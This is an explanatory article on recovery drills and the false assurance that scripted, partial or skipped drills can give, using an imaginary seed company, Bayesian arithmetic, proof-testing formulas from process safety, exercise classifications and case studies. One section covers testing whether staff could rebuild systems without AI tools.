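# Scripted, partial and skipped recovery drills and the false assurance they give

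## What a recovery drill is and how it can mislead

A recovery drill is a planned rehearsal of restoring a service, system or capability after its loss. Drills range from a meeting in which staff talk through what they would do if the servers burned to switching off the real servers. Organisations run them because disasters are rare. Most people who would have to rebuild a payroll system or a hospital's records after a fire have never done it, and the written plan is a guess until somebody tries it. A passed drill gives some evidence that the plan works. How much depends on what the drill included and who arranged the conditions, so a manager who hears only that it passed can easily believe more than it showed.

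Larkfield Seeds is an imaginary company of forty people that sells garden seeds online. It runs four programs on a few servers in a back room: a database of customers and orders, the web shop, a warehouse program that prints packing slips, and a login server that checks passwords for the staff and the other three programs. When the login server is down, neither the staff nor the other programs can log in.

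### Backups, standbys and bare machines

Every night Larkfield backs up its data by copying it to a storage firm across town. On Sundays the company copies everything, and on other nights only what has changed, so a restore on Friday morning needs Sunday's copy plus four nights of changes, loaded in order. If one night's copy is unreadable, the later ones are unusable. *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how Google's engineers protect stored data, describes a larger case in which a full copy made three years ago, followed by daily changes, leaves a chain of more than 1,000 backups, any of which could fail.

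Restoring a backup means loading the copied data back so that programs can use it. People in the trade say that nobody wants backups, only restores. McDonald and Reilly (2017) go further in *Creating better disaster recovery plans*, saying that you don't really have backups if you have never tested restoring them. Such a test needs someone who knows how to put the data back into the database, which is harder than fetching it.

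Larkfield has a second defence, a set of standby servers in a rented data centre that receive a copy of each order within seconds. If the back room loses power, staff point the shop at the standby. Moving a running service from a failed site or machine to a standby one is called failover. It is fast, but it protects against different problems than a backup does. If a clerk deletes the customer list by mistake, the deletion reaches the standby seconds later, which is why Google warns that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". Standbys also deteriorate without anyone noticing. A title from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes the extreme case, the "gently rotting disaster recovery site", a replica that a team builds for a major emergency and uses at no other time.

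Now suppose that ransomware encrypts the machines in the back room and the standby together. Larkfield needs a full restoration, which means bringing back a whole service from backups or bare machines (computers with nothing on them), in the right order, until users can work. Staff must find bare machines, install operating systems, set up the network, bring up the login server and then the database, load five nights of backups, start the shop and the warehouse program, and check that an order placed on the website produces a packing slip. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* likewise includes bringing every service back up on the restored data as part of recovery.

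At some point in that sequence, the engineer asks the storage firm for the backups and needs a password. The password is in a password manager that ran on one of the encrypted servers. The password manager is a hidden dependency, something a recovery needs that nobody has listed and that people notice only when it is missing.

Larkfield's directors have set two recovery targets. The recovery time objective is the longest an organisation will allow a service to take to come back, and theirs is eight hours. The recovery point objective is how old the newest usable copy of the data may be. Larkfield backs up nightly, so it accepts losing up to a day's orders. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds the maximum tolerable downtime, which is the total outage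 the business will accept. The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than that. After an eight-hour rebuild, Larkfield's clerks would still need perhaps three hours to retype lost orders from confirmation emails, making the total outage about eleven hours.

### Skipped, partial and scripted drills

A skipped drill is a test of full restoration that someone planned, required or assumed would happen, but that nobody ran. Larkfield's insurer requires a full restoration test every year, but the engineer has postponed it three years in a row because spring is the busy season and each autumn there is new software to install. A drill also counts as skipped if the directors just assumed that someone was testing restoration.

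A partial drill runs for real but leaves out components that actual recovery depends on. One Sunday, Larkfield restores the database, the shop and the warehouse program onto spare machines and successfully processes a test order. However, the restored programs check passwords using the old login server, which is still running in the back room. A fire would have destroyed that server too. Leaving out the label printer would not make the drill partial if staff could write labels by hand.

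In a scripted drill, somebody arranges the timing, conditions or outcome beforehand in ways that make passing easier than real recovery. The next year Larkfield runs a complete drill, this time including the login server and rebuilding all four programs from bare machines. The drill is still scripted, because the engineer picked the date six weeks ahead, bought servers identical to the old ones, and kept the day clear for the only two people who know the system well. The night before, the engineer also found that one backup was unreadable and made a fresh one.

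Conversely, a drill can be unscripted but partial. Without telling anyone, the managing director pulls the cable out of the database server at noon on a Tuesday and asks the staff to restore it from backup on another machine. They manage it in four hours, again with the login server running. Nobody made the drill easier for them, but it didn't test whether they could recover without the login server. Completeness and realism vary separately, so showing that a drill had one doesn't show that it had the other.

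A drill can be scripted without any intent to deceive. Larkfield's engineer replaced the bad backup because leaving it broken would have been irresponsible. Advance notice is not a fault in itself either, since a warning can keep customers from harm without making the recovery any easier. The conditions that make a drill easier can also be hard to notice. Swanson and colleagues note that several organisations may contract with one vendor for the same alternate site, which may be unable to hold them all if a disaster strikes enough of them at once. If Larkfield books that site for a quiet weekend, it rehearses with capacity it would not have in a regional flood.

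Google also criticizes recovery tests that are "a manual, staged event". They become drudgery, so people don't run them deeply or often enough for the results to deserve confidence. Google's remedy is to automate the tests and run them continuously. This works well against infrequent testing but helps less with a problem like Larkfield's missing password, because an automated restore normally starts with its credentials already in place.

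A skipped drill, unlike a scripted or partial one, leaves nothing to inspect. It can also go unnoticed when other drills do take place. Larkfield fails over to its standby every quarter without trouble, and with four successes a year on file, nobody thinks to ask about restoration, which it has never done.

### False assurance

False assurance is any increase in confidence in recovery beyond what the drill's evidence justifies. Suppose a Larkfield director thought the company had a 50% chance of meeting its eight-hour target before that Sunday drill, and a 90% chance afterwards. If a drill without the login server justified only 60%, the false assurance is the remaining 30 percentage points.

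On this definition, false assurance is a person's belief that goes beyond the evidence, so a scripted, partial or skipped drill does not always produce it. A partial drill produces none if the report states plainly that the login server stayed up and the directors adjust their beliefs to match. A skipped drill supplies no evidence, so any comfort people draw from the line in the insurance policy is entirely unwarranted. Even if Larkfield one day recovers perfectly well, the director was still falsely assured, because the evidence did not support that belief when the director held it.

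Simple unpreparedness is different from false assurance. The bakery next door keeps its orders on one laptop with no backup. The owner knows that the orders would be lost if the laptop died, and so keeps a paper order book as well. Larkfield threw its paper order book away after the drill passed. The distinction matters mainly because people who wrongly think they can recover may drop precautions that they would take if they knew they couldn't.

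Drills can justify confidence. In February 2011 Gmail lost a significant amount of user data, and Google turned to a tape backup system that it had never used at scale to restore live customer data. Its engineers had simulated similar restores many times. They estimated how long the work would take, recovered more than 99% of the data within that time, and had every account back within several hours of the estimate. This is a single success reported by Google itself, but the accurate estimate is a good sign that the engineers had learned something true from the rehearsals. Google also cautions in the same chapter that parts of a recovery process can break even after a recent success, so confidence that was once justified can become false assurance without anyone doing anything.

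### Hard cases

Suppose Larkfield attempts a full restoration, takes nineteen hours instead of the target of eight, and reports the result accurately. The drill failed, but it gave no false assurance, because it rightly lowered confidence in the company's ability to recover on time. Even a scripted drill is informative when it fails, since a team that cannot recover under favourable conditions is unlikely to do better under bad ones. False assurance can still arise later if the engineer fixes the cause of the delay and the directors then treat the eight-hour target as met without anyone running the restoration again.

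A rehearsal meant only for training is harder to classify. Suppose a new employee rebuilds the login server while the engineer stands alongside and supplies each command. This is a recovery drill by the broad definition, and somebody has arranged the outcome. Yet calling it scripted seems wrong, because a lesson has no pass mark that the help could make easier to reach. Swanson and colleagues separate training from tests and exercises for much the same reason, since training teaches people their roles while a test measures whether something works. Their demanding goal for training is that staff can carry out their recovery roles without the written plan in front of them. The lesson becomes a scripted drill when somebody records it as a successful test.

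A buyer at Larkfield deletes the spring price list, and the engineer restores it in ten minutes. Nobody planned this, so it isn't a drill, though it is a little evidence that the backups are readable. If the engineer retrieves a file every month on purpose, that is a drill, and a sensible one; the NIST guide recommends regular checks that files come back from backup without errors or lost data. Whether the drill is partial depends on the claim it has to support. It is a complete test of whether Larkfield can retrieve a file, but it leaves out nearly everything needed to test whether Larkfield could reopen after a fire.

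### Rebuilding without the AI

A reconstitution test checks whether people can rebuild a technical capability after losing the systems, staff or AI tools that normally sustain it. (The NIST guide uses "reconstitution" more narrowly, for the last phase of a recovery plan, when staff return a recovered system to normal operation.) If Larkfield's engineer retired and an AI agent took over the upkeep of the four programs, restores would still work as long as the agent performed them. In a reconstitution test, the staff would have to do the rebuilding without the agent.

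The question matters now at the companies that develop AI, because AI writes most of their code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists OpenAI among the developers that report 75% or more. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves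 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

None of these figures measures whether the engineers could manage without AI. Someone who directs and reviews code all day may keep the ability to write it for years. The evidence that this ability is slipping is mostly anecdotal. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months, and another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who will "barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which AI use impaired developers' understanding, code reading and debugging as they learned an unfamiliar library. Those developers were learners, so the result is better evidence about whether newcomers acquire the skill than about whether veterans lose it.

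Science and industry have survived people letting old skills go, but *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that in those cases the understanding usually passed to other humans, such as specialists, toolmakers or teachers. AI can take over a task without any human holding the understanding. The paper compares this with the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a computer check of more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because humans had designed its strategy and could follow the program. An AI developer whose staff no longer read the code may have nobody with that understanding. If the developer lost its own model, it could perhaps borrow a rival's, so the missing skill would matter only if the loss were fairly widespread.

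The comprehension audit proposed by Bodkin and colleagues is the closest existing proposal to a reconstitution test. Auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible, who get too little notice to cram. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes such proof of understanding a condition of continuing development. However, the audit only tests whether people can explain their work, and a team that explains its training system very well might still need months to build another one by hand.

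## How much a passed drill proves

Suppose a Larkfield director thinks the company has a 50% chance of being able to rebuild its four programs after a fire, and then a drill passes. How much more confident the director should become depends on how often such a drill passes when the recovery plan works and how often it passes when the plan is broken. People tend to forget the second rate, but the director learns nothing from a drill that every company passes, prepared or not.

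### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Applied to a drill, it is:

P(works | pass) = P(pass | works) × P(works) ÷ [P(pass | works) × P(works) + P(pass | broken) × P(broken)]

Imagine 200 companies in Larkfield's position, half of them with plans that work. Suppose they all run a realistic drill that 95% of the working plans and 10% of the broken ones pass. Of the 105 companies that pass, 95 could really recover, so a pass should raise the director's confidence that the plan works from 50% to about 90%. Suppose instead they run a scripted drill that 98% of the working plans and 85% of the broken ones pass. Then 183 companies pass but only 98 of them could recover, so a pass should raise the director's confidence to only about 54%. A director whose confidence rises to 90% anyway has 36 percentage points of false assurance.

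The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pass suggests that the plan works. It is the chance of a pass if the plan works divided by the chance of a pass if it is broken, which is 9.5 for the realistic drill and about 1.15 for the scripted one. Multiplying the odds before the drill by this ratio gives the odds after a pass, whatever the starting point. A more pessimistic director who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should move to about 70% after the realistic pass and 22% after the scripted one.

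| Drill | Working plans that pass | Broken plans that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Partial, finding 60% of faults | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Scripted | 98% | 85% | 54% | 12% |

Every row starts from 50%. A failed scripted drill lowers the director's estimate to 12%, but only 17 of the 200 companies would fail one.

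Larkfield would need about sixteen scripted passes to match the evidence from one realistic pass, even if each year's result were independent of the last. In practice the results are not independent. If the plan passed last year because the engineer replaced a bad backup the night before, it will probably pass this year for the same reason, and the second pass adds almost nothing. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) makes the same point about software tests, where 2,000 results that depend on one another can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

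Zhao also separates two purposes of testing that drills often mix up. Debug testing looks for failures so that people can fix them, as a driving instructor makes a learner repeat the hard manoeuvres. Acceptance testing estimates how a system will perform in real use, as a driving examination does for a learner on ordinary roads. Larkfield's engineer did useful debugging by finding the unreadable backup the night before the drill. Treating the drill itself as an acceptance test was a mistake, because the unreadable backup was the best evidence of the state of Larkfield's backups.

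A long list of faults fixed after a drill is also weak evidence. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that strikes every five years would prevent 0.2.

### The formula for partial tests

A drill that leaves out the login server will pass even if the login server is broken. The table shows how this affects one drill. Over several years, it also matters how long a fault can go unnoticed in the untested part. Engineers who maintain emergency equipment in chemical plants and on oil platforms long ago worked out the arithmetic for this.

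Their field is functional safety, and its main international standards are IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. A typical device is a valve that must close if the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It may stand open for years without anyone needing it, and it can break during that time without anyone noticing, which is also true of a recovery plan. Engineers therefore run proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal hidden failures. For a single device that gets frequent partial tests and occasional full ones, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give a formula that comes to this:

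average unavailability ≈ C·λ·T1/2 + (1 − C)·λ·T2/2

- Average unavailability is the share of the time during which the device would not work if somebody needed it. The standards call it the average probability of failure on demand.
- λ (lambda) is the rate of silent breakage, here in breakages per year.
- C is the test coverage, the share of those breakages that the partial test reveals.
- T1 is the time between partial tests.
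- T2 is the time between full tests, which reveal everything.

The halves are there because a breakage can happen at any moment between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average.

Suppose Larkfield's ability to recover breaks silently at a rate of 10% a year, for example because somebody changes a password or a disk fails. With a full test every year, the average unavailability is 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%. Now suppose the annual drill covers only 60% of the possible faults, and the company tests the rest every five years. The covered faults contribute 0.6 × 0.1 × 1/2, or 3%, and the others contribute 0.4 × 0.1 × 5/2, or 10%. The total is 13%, although Larkfield still runs a drill every year and may well pass every one.

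Running the partial drill more often hardly helps. Going from yearly to monthly would bring the 13% down to about 10%, while keeping it yearly and testing everything every two years would bring it down to 7%. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows the same effect for a hypothetical valve. With a full test every four years and no partial tests, the valve's unavailability is 0.032. Adding quarterly partial tests cuts that to 0.015, but even hourly ones could not get it below 0.014, because the faults they don't test for account for nearly all of what is left. If nobody ever tests what the partial test leaves out, T2 becomes the whole life of the system.

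The average also understates the risk towards the end of the cycle. Just after Larkfield passes its fourth partial drill in a row, the untested part has gone four years without a check and has about a 15% chance of being broken.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula assumes that the chance of a breakage grows in a straight line with time, but the real probability levels off because something already broken cannot break again. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) derive the exact version in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*. It gives 4.8% for Larkfield's full annual tests and 12.0% for the partial ones, compared with the approximate 5% and 13%. They reserve the approximation for cases where λ times the full-test interval is far below 0.01. Larkfield's figure is 0.5, yet the approximation is still within about one percentage point.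 If recovery broke about once a year, the approximate formula would give an impossible unavailability of 130%.

Other assumptions matter more than the algebra. HSE limits the method to equipment that people need no more than once a year, and much less often than they test it, because otherwise an emergency may expose a fault before a test does. Brissaud and colleagues assume that equipment breaks at a constant rate, that any fault found in a test is repaired immediately, and that a full test leaves everything as good as new. Failures in recovery plans probably cluster, for example in the week when a company moves to new software, so a constant rate describes them only crudely.

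The coverage figure also accounts for what a test leaves out, but not for conditions that somebody has made easy. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a perfect test assumes, among other things, that its conditions are identical to those of a real demand. Preconditioning, such as working a stiff valve loose shortly before its test, violates that assumption, and C does not change to reflect it. Lundteigen and Rausand call the full test "ideal, but often unrealistic" in *Testing and Maintenance*, though reliability assessments often assume it.

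### Emergency shutdown valves

The best-measured partial test is probably the partial-stroke test of emergency shutdown valves. Closing such a valve completely usually means stopping the plant, so operators move it through perhaps 5% to 20% of its travel and back while production continues. This shows whether the valve is stuck. Kriescher (2025) explains in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* that it cannot show whether the valve would close fully, close in time, or leak once shut.

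To estimate the coverage, engineers list the ways the valve can fail, multiply each one's share of all dangerous failures by the chance that a partial stroke would reveal it, and add the results. In Rausand and Lundteigen's worked example, a partial stroke reveals every failure in which the valve never starts moving (32% of dangerous failures) or starts late (16%). It reveals 70% of the failures in which the valve moves too slowly (24% of dangerous failures), and none of those in which it stops partway (8%) or leaks (20%). The total is about 65%, which falls to about 58% when multiplied by 0.89, their allowance for untrustworthy readings from the test equipment.

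A test that moves a valve through a fifth of its travel may find more than half of the dangerous faults, so partial tests can be well worth running, but nobody knows their coverage very precisely. Kriescher's estimates for partial strokes range from 36% to 44% assuming the test reveals half of the relevant failures, and from 54% to 80% on more generous assumptions. The highest published estimate is 70%. For HSE's hypothetical valve, tested partially every quarter and fully every four years, increasing coverage from 40% to 80% reduces unavailability from 2% to 0.8%.

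Even for the full-stroke test, published estimates of coverage range from 35% to 90%, partly because only some of them include a test for leaks. Kriescher collected maintenance records for 387 valves over about 54 million operating hours and estimated coverage at 81% to 87%. The data are good by the standards of the field, but they measure coverage only indirectly. Kriescher calculated the share of recorded failures that were of the two kinds a full stroke should reveal, failure to close and slow closing, and assumed that the test would catch all of them.

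The person running the test can also miss a fault that is in plain view. Four experts whom Kriescher consulted put the chance of human error at roughly 1% with a clear procedure, decent conditions and a competent tester, and at about 35% with a bad procedure, poor conditions and an inadequately trained tester. These figures are judgements, not counts of observed mistakes. If they are roughly right, a test designed to catch 85% of faults would catch only about 55% in the second case.

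How a company uses partial tests matters as much as their coverage. Rausand and Lundteigen describe two strategies. A plant can add partial tests to its existing schedule and become safer, or it can use them to justify fewer full tests and save money, with the calculated risk unchanged. The second strategy depends on an accurate coverage estimate. Suppose Larkfield adds a monthly drill that it believes covers 60% of faults, and stretches the interval between full tests from 12 months to about 29. Its calculated unavailability stays at about 5%. If the drill actually covers 40%, unavailability is about 7%, and the drill results would not reveal the difference. Kriescher concludes that some plants could double the interval between full tests, but concedes that the higher partial-stroke estimates "seem overly optimistic".

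Measuring coverage requires full tests. Brissaud and colleagues examined records for a set of oxygen sensors that got three partial tests and one full test each year. The partial tests found 16 failed sensors and the full tests found another 35. After allowing for faults that arose after the year's last partial test, the researchers estimated the coverage at 42%. An organisation that has never run a full restoration has nothing to compare its partial drills with, so its coverage figure is a guess.

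Valves are also easier to study than recovery plans. Hundreds of similar valves are in service, and they fail for physical reasons that stay much the same from year to year. Every company's recovery plan is different, and its staff keep changing it. The percentages for valves therefore shouldn't carry over to recovery drills, although the finding that untested parts come to account for most of the risk should still apply.

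### Why a few passes say little about rare failures

Larkfield has failed over to its standby four times this year without trouble. If half of all such attempts failed, four successes in a row would still happen about 6% of the time, so the record barely rules out a failure rate that high.

If something has gone wrong zero times in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure probability that would give a clean record a 5% chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications. With fewer attempts, the equation has to be solved exactly. For Larkfield's four failovers the upper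 limit is 53%, and for ten it would be 26%.

A company needs about 300 drills without a failure to show in this way that recovery fails less than 1% of the time. That would take three centuries at one drill a year. Automated restores can reach that number in months, but their results cover only the faults they can reveal.

How much a clean record proves also depends on how hard somebody looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to drills. If thirty drills passed but nobody placed a test order at the end of any of them, those passes don't show that the system fully recovered.

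The rule can also overstate risk. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the overstatement compounds when people combine several of the rule's limits. Suppose a restoration has five steps that fail independently, and each has passed 30 separate tests. The rule gives an upper limit of 10% for each step's chance of failure, and combining the five limits gives 41% for the whole restoration. But if the failure rate were that high, several steps would have had to pass all their tests by luck. Analysed together, the same results give a limit of about 10% for the whole restoration, provided that nothing goes wrong in the handover from one step to the next. That is a big assumption, and testing the steps separately doesn't check it.

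### How a pass ages

If recovery breaks silently at 10% a year, 90% confidence from passing a realistic drill falls to about 82% after one year and 67% after three. This calculation assumes a gradual decline, but Zhao notes that a change in software, hardware, configuration or environment can invalidate a reliability claim outright. If Larkfield moves its customer database to a new supplier just after a perfect drill, most of what the drill showed about the database no longer applies.

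Testing everything again after every change would be impractical, so safety engineers have tried to work out which results a change affects. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes storing each piece of evidence with a version number and a list of its inputs and their versions. When an input changes, a program can then find every result that relied on it, directly or through another analysis. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, consider what an engineer should do next. Sometimes an established analysis can determine whether the old evidence still supports the claim. Where none exists, the choice depends on cost, since repeating a cheap check is easier than arguing that the old result still holds, while a test in a physical facility may be expensive to run again.

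Larkfield could do a simple version of this by listing the machines, software versions, passwords and people that each drill used. If the engineer who ran the last restoration left, the directors would know to review its result. But the list would not include hidden dependencies, so a change to one would not trigger a new test.

Repairs are changes too, and people tend to give them too much credit. When a test fails and engineers fix the cause, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting passes again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites this result from Littlewood and Wright (1997). In their example, an assessor needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses of a program will all succeed. After one failure,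 the total rises to 9,229.

### But nobody knows these probabilities

The numbers in this arithmetic are assumptions. No company has run its drill on a hundred broken recovery plans to see how many pass, and the 50% starting point is a guess. The result is therefore too rough to justify a decimal place, and anyone who reports that confidence in recovery is now 90.5% deserves suspicion.

Still, rough estimates are enough to compare the drills. Suppose the director thinks a realistic drill would pass between 5% and 25% of broken plans, and a scripted one between 70% and 95%. Starting from 50%, a realistic pass then justifies confidence of between 79% and 95%, and a scripted one between 51% and 58%, so the ranges are far from overlapping. The director can also estimate the likelihood ratio by asking the engineer to name some faults that would have made the drill fail. If neither of them can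 think of many, the ratio is close to 1. Better still, a colleague could secretly corrupt a copy of a backup before a practice restoration and see whether anyone notices.

The starting probability is harder to pin down. In one method, developed by Salako and Muhammad, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, such as how likely the failure probability is to fall within certain ranges, and then find the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with those statements. The figure of 4,602 clean tests assumes that every possible failure probability is equally likely at the outset. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who commits to much less than that needs 46,861 clean tests. With some sets of weak beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

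*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues the opposite, that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends that assessors put everything they know into the starting probability and then report the full range of uncertainty, because deliberately pessimistic bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. This seems the more practical advice for recovery drills. No company will run 46,861 full restorations, and a standard that no drill could meet would give managers no reason to prefer a good drill to a bad one.

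With either approach, though, if Larkfield's directors run only one or two drills a year, their confidence will depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. They therefore need reasons for that belief that don't come from drills, such as whether the engineer has ever rebuilt a server like this one and whether anyone keeps the passwords on paper.

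## What tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises can establish

Larkfield's directors could meet to discuss what to do after a fire, have the engineer restore the database onto a spare machine, or switch everything off and rebuild it. The company could record any of these as a successful recovery exercise, but each is evidence for a different claim. Much of the vocabulary for telling them apart comes from two American documents, which use some of the same words differently.

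### Two classifications

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) separates exercises from tests. An exercise simulates an emergency and leaves the working systems alone. In a tabletop exercise, staff sit in a classroom while a facilitator describes a scenario, such as a power failure in a data centre, and asks what they would do. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated environment, for example by notifying colleagues or setting up equipment. A test measures whether the systems themselves work, using those in daily use if possible. Staff might cut the power to a server, or time a chain of phone calls until it reaches everybody.

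The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) is a guide to exercises for emergencies in general. It uses "drill" only for the rehearsal of a single operation. In tabletop exercises, players work through a list of problems, and the organisers remind them that they are in a "no-fault environment". Functional exercises mostly involve managers, who respond in real time to events that controllers feed them from a prepared list. The managers usually only pretend to send out people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, the people and equipment really move, often from several organisations.

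The two documents differ most on the term "full-scale". In the NIST guide, a full-scale exercise is the largest kind of functional exercise, which covers every part of the plan but is still a simulation. Larkfield would learn most from a rehearsal on the real servers, with the real staff, in conditions close to an actual loss. Under the NIST guide, that would be a comprehensive test. A company can therefore truthfully report a full-scale exercise without having switched anything off.

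Both documents also use the word "validate" loosely. FEMA lists validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop, but a discussion can only show that a plan makes sense to the people who would use it. The table shows what a good result from each type of exercise supports, using "full-scale" in the demanding sense.

| Exercise | Claims that a good result supports | Claims that it cannot support |
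|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | People know their roles and who decides what. The participants see no gap in the plan. | Any procedure works. The backups are readable. The service would come back in time. |
| Functional | The rehearsed procedures run, and these staff can carry them out. | The parts left out would work. The whole service would come back in time. |
| Full-scale | The service came back, and took this long. | It would come back after a different kind of loss, with other staff, or next year. |

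### Losing the data centre

Suppose Larkfield has cancelled its standby to save money, so a fire in the back room, now its only data centre, would mean a full restoration. The recovery plan has six faults:

- Nobody but the managing director can approve the purchase of new servers.
- The supplier needs five days to deliver them.
- The plan doesn't mention the login server.
- The password for the backups is in a password manager in the back room.
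- Wednesday's backup is unreadable.
- The rebuild takes nineteen hours, and the target is eight.

Larkfield starts with a tabletop. The facilitator announces that the managing director is on a long flight, someone asks who can pay for the servers, and nobody knows. A clerk phones the supplier and learns about the five days. When another clerk asks how the staff would log in, the engineer notices that the plan leaves out the login server. Finding the missing password depends more on luck, because it stays hidden if the engineer says "we get the backups from the storage firm" and the conversation moves on. The engineer guesses that the rebuild will take about six hours, and nobody present knows enough to object. The unreadable backup will almost certainly not come up, because everyone believes the backups work, so the meeting's likelihood ratio on that point is close to 1.

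Next, in a functional exercise, the engineer loads the week's backups onto a spare machine. Wednesday's backup fails immediately. The engineer also learns how long the database takes to load, which improves the estimate for the whole rebuild. But the login server and the password manager are still running in the back room, so the engineer uses both without thinking. The exercise doesn't involve buying anything either, so the problems with approval and delivery don't arise.

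The tabletop therefore revealed three faults that the functional exercise did not. A discussion can cover parts of a recovery that a narrow technical exercise leaves out, so a higher class of exercise does not necessarily cover everything that a lower one does.

Finally, Larkfield switches off the back room one Sunday and rebuilds everything elsewhere. This reveals the missing login server, the lost password, the bad backup (if nobody has replaced it) and the nineteen hours. It misses the other two faults, in approval and delivery, if the company bought the machines beforehand with the managing director's signature. Success would also prove little about whether Larkfield could recover from ransomware, which might encrypt the backups too.

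### Tabletops at the University of Michigan

Simon (2025), in *Running Disaster Recovery Plan Tabletop Exercises*, describes how a team of thirteen staff and two managers used discussions of this kind. The team looks after more than 70 basic computing services at the University of Michigan. It tested each recovery plan at least once a year, but for most plans the test was one person thinking it through alone. Only a few people built a new machine, restored the service from backup and compared it with the running one. Few plans gave any steps beyond "Rebuild from scratch" and "Restore from tape".

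In February and March 2024 the team spent two days on three tabletop exercises. One concerned an intruder in the campus data centre who might steal equipment, destroy it, or destroy some of it to hide a theft. The staff learned that a research grant required one server to stay in a particular locked rack, so they could not move it to another site. Nobody knew whether all the disks were encrypted, so that a thief couldn't read them, or what the emergency power-off button would do. The team had a view about the button but realised that the people who run the building might know better. More discussion would not have answered either question, but the questions might not have come up without the exercise.

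In another, worse scenario, an attacker had taken over the system that runs the team's virtual machines (computers that exist as software on shared hardware), along with the backups stored on it. If the attacker then waited for the separate tape backups to expire, the team would have to rebuild everything without a backup it could trust. One participant called the exercise "terrifying", so it doesn't seem to have given false assurance.

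The exercises also produced a list of shared dependencies that some staff had thought "too obvious to list". The list included power, cooling, the network, the password manager, the time service that the login system relies on, and the place where the team stores its documentation. Two of Larkfield's hidden faults would have been on it. Simon also asked people to add up their own estimates. If new hardware takes two days and restoring the data takes another four, nobody can promise to restore the service in less than six.

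Staff played the parts of absent people, including the Dean's Office and the network team, so the exercises tested the team's guesses about how those people would act. The team judged success by its own closing discussions and a survey. The first day scored 4.30 out of 5 from ten respondents and the second 4.71 from seven. These scores show that people found the days worthwhile, but they don't measure whether the plans would work.

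In one earlier failure, the scheduled tasks that copied archived sites to long-term storage disappeared during an upgrade of the web servers, and nobody noticed until the older backups had expired. A tabletop exercise would have caught this only if somebody had remembered that the tasks existed. Even restoring the server and comparing it with the running one might not have helped, because the tasks were missing from both.

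### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 more than 300 officials met for eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan the response to an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. Beriwal (2006), head of IEM, the contractor that ran the exercise, explained it to a US Senate committee in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*. Writing a plan, training people to use it and then exercising it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years. The Pam exercise shortened this process by having officials write the plan while working through the scenario. Three smaller workshops followed, the last on 23 and 24 August 2005, just before Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August.

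The scenario was good. IEM's scientists had 53 days to prepare it, and many of their projections were close to what happened.

| | Projected for Pam | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons in Louisiana |
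| Share of people evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | More than 60,000 | About 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 people missing |

Beriwal suggests that Pam helped cause the largest difference, because officials who had seen the projected deaths pushed harder for evacuation. That is plausible, but accurate forecasts and heavy media coverage also encouraged people to leave, and IEM had an obvious interest in the answer. The evidence is better for some specific ideas from the workshops. Rescuers took people to nearby high ground and left it to others to move them on, as the participants had planned. Two of the three planned medical staging areas opened at the intended universities. The first workshop also showed that nobody had a plan for schooling displaced children, and Katrina later displaced more than 247,000 pupils.

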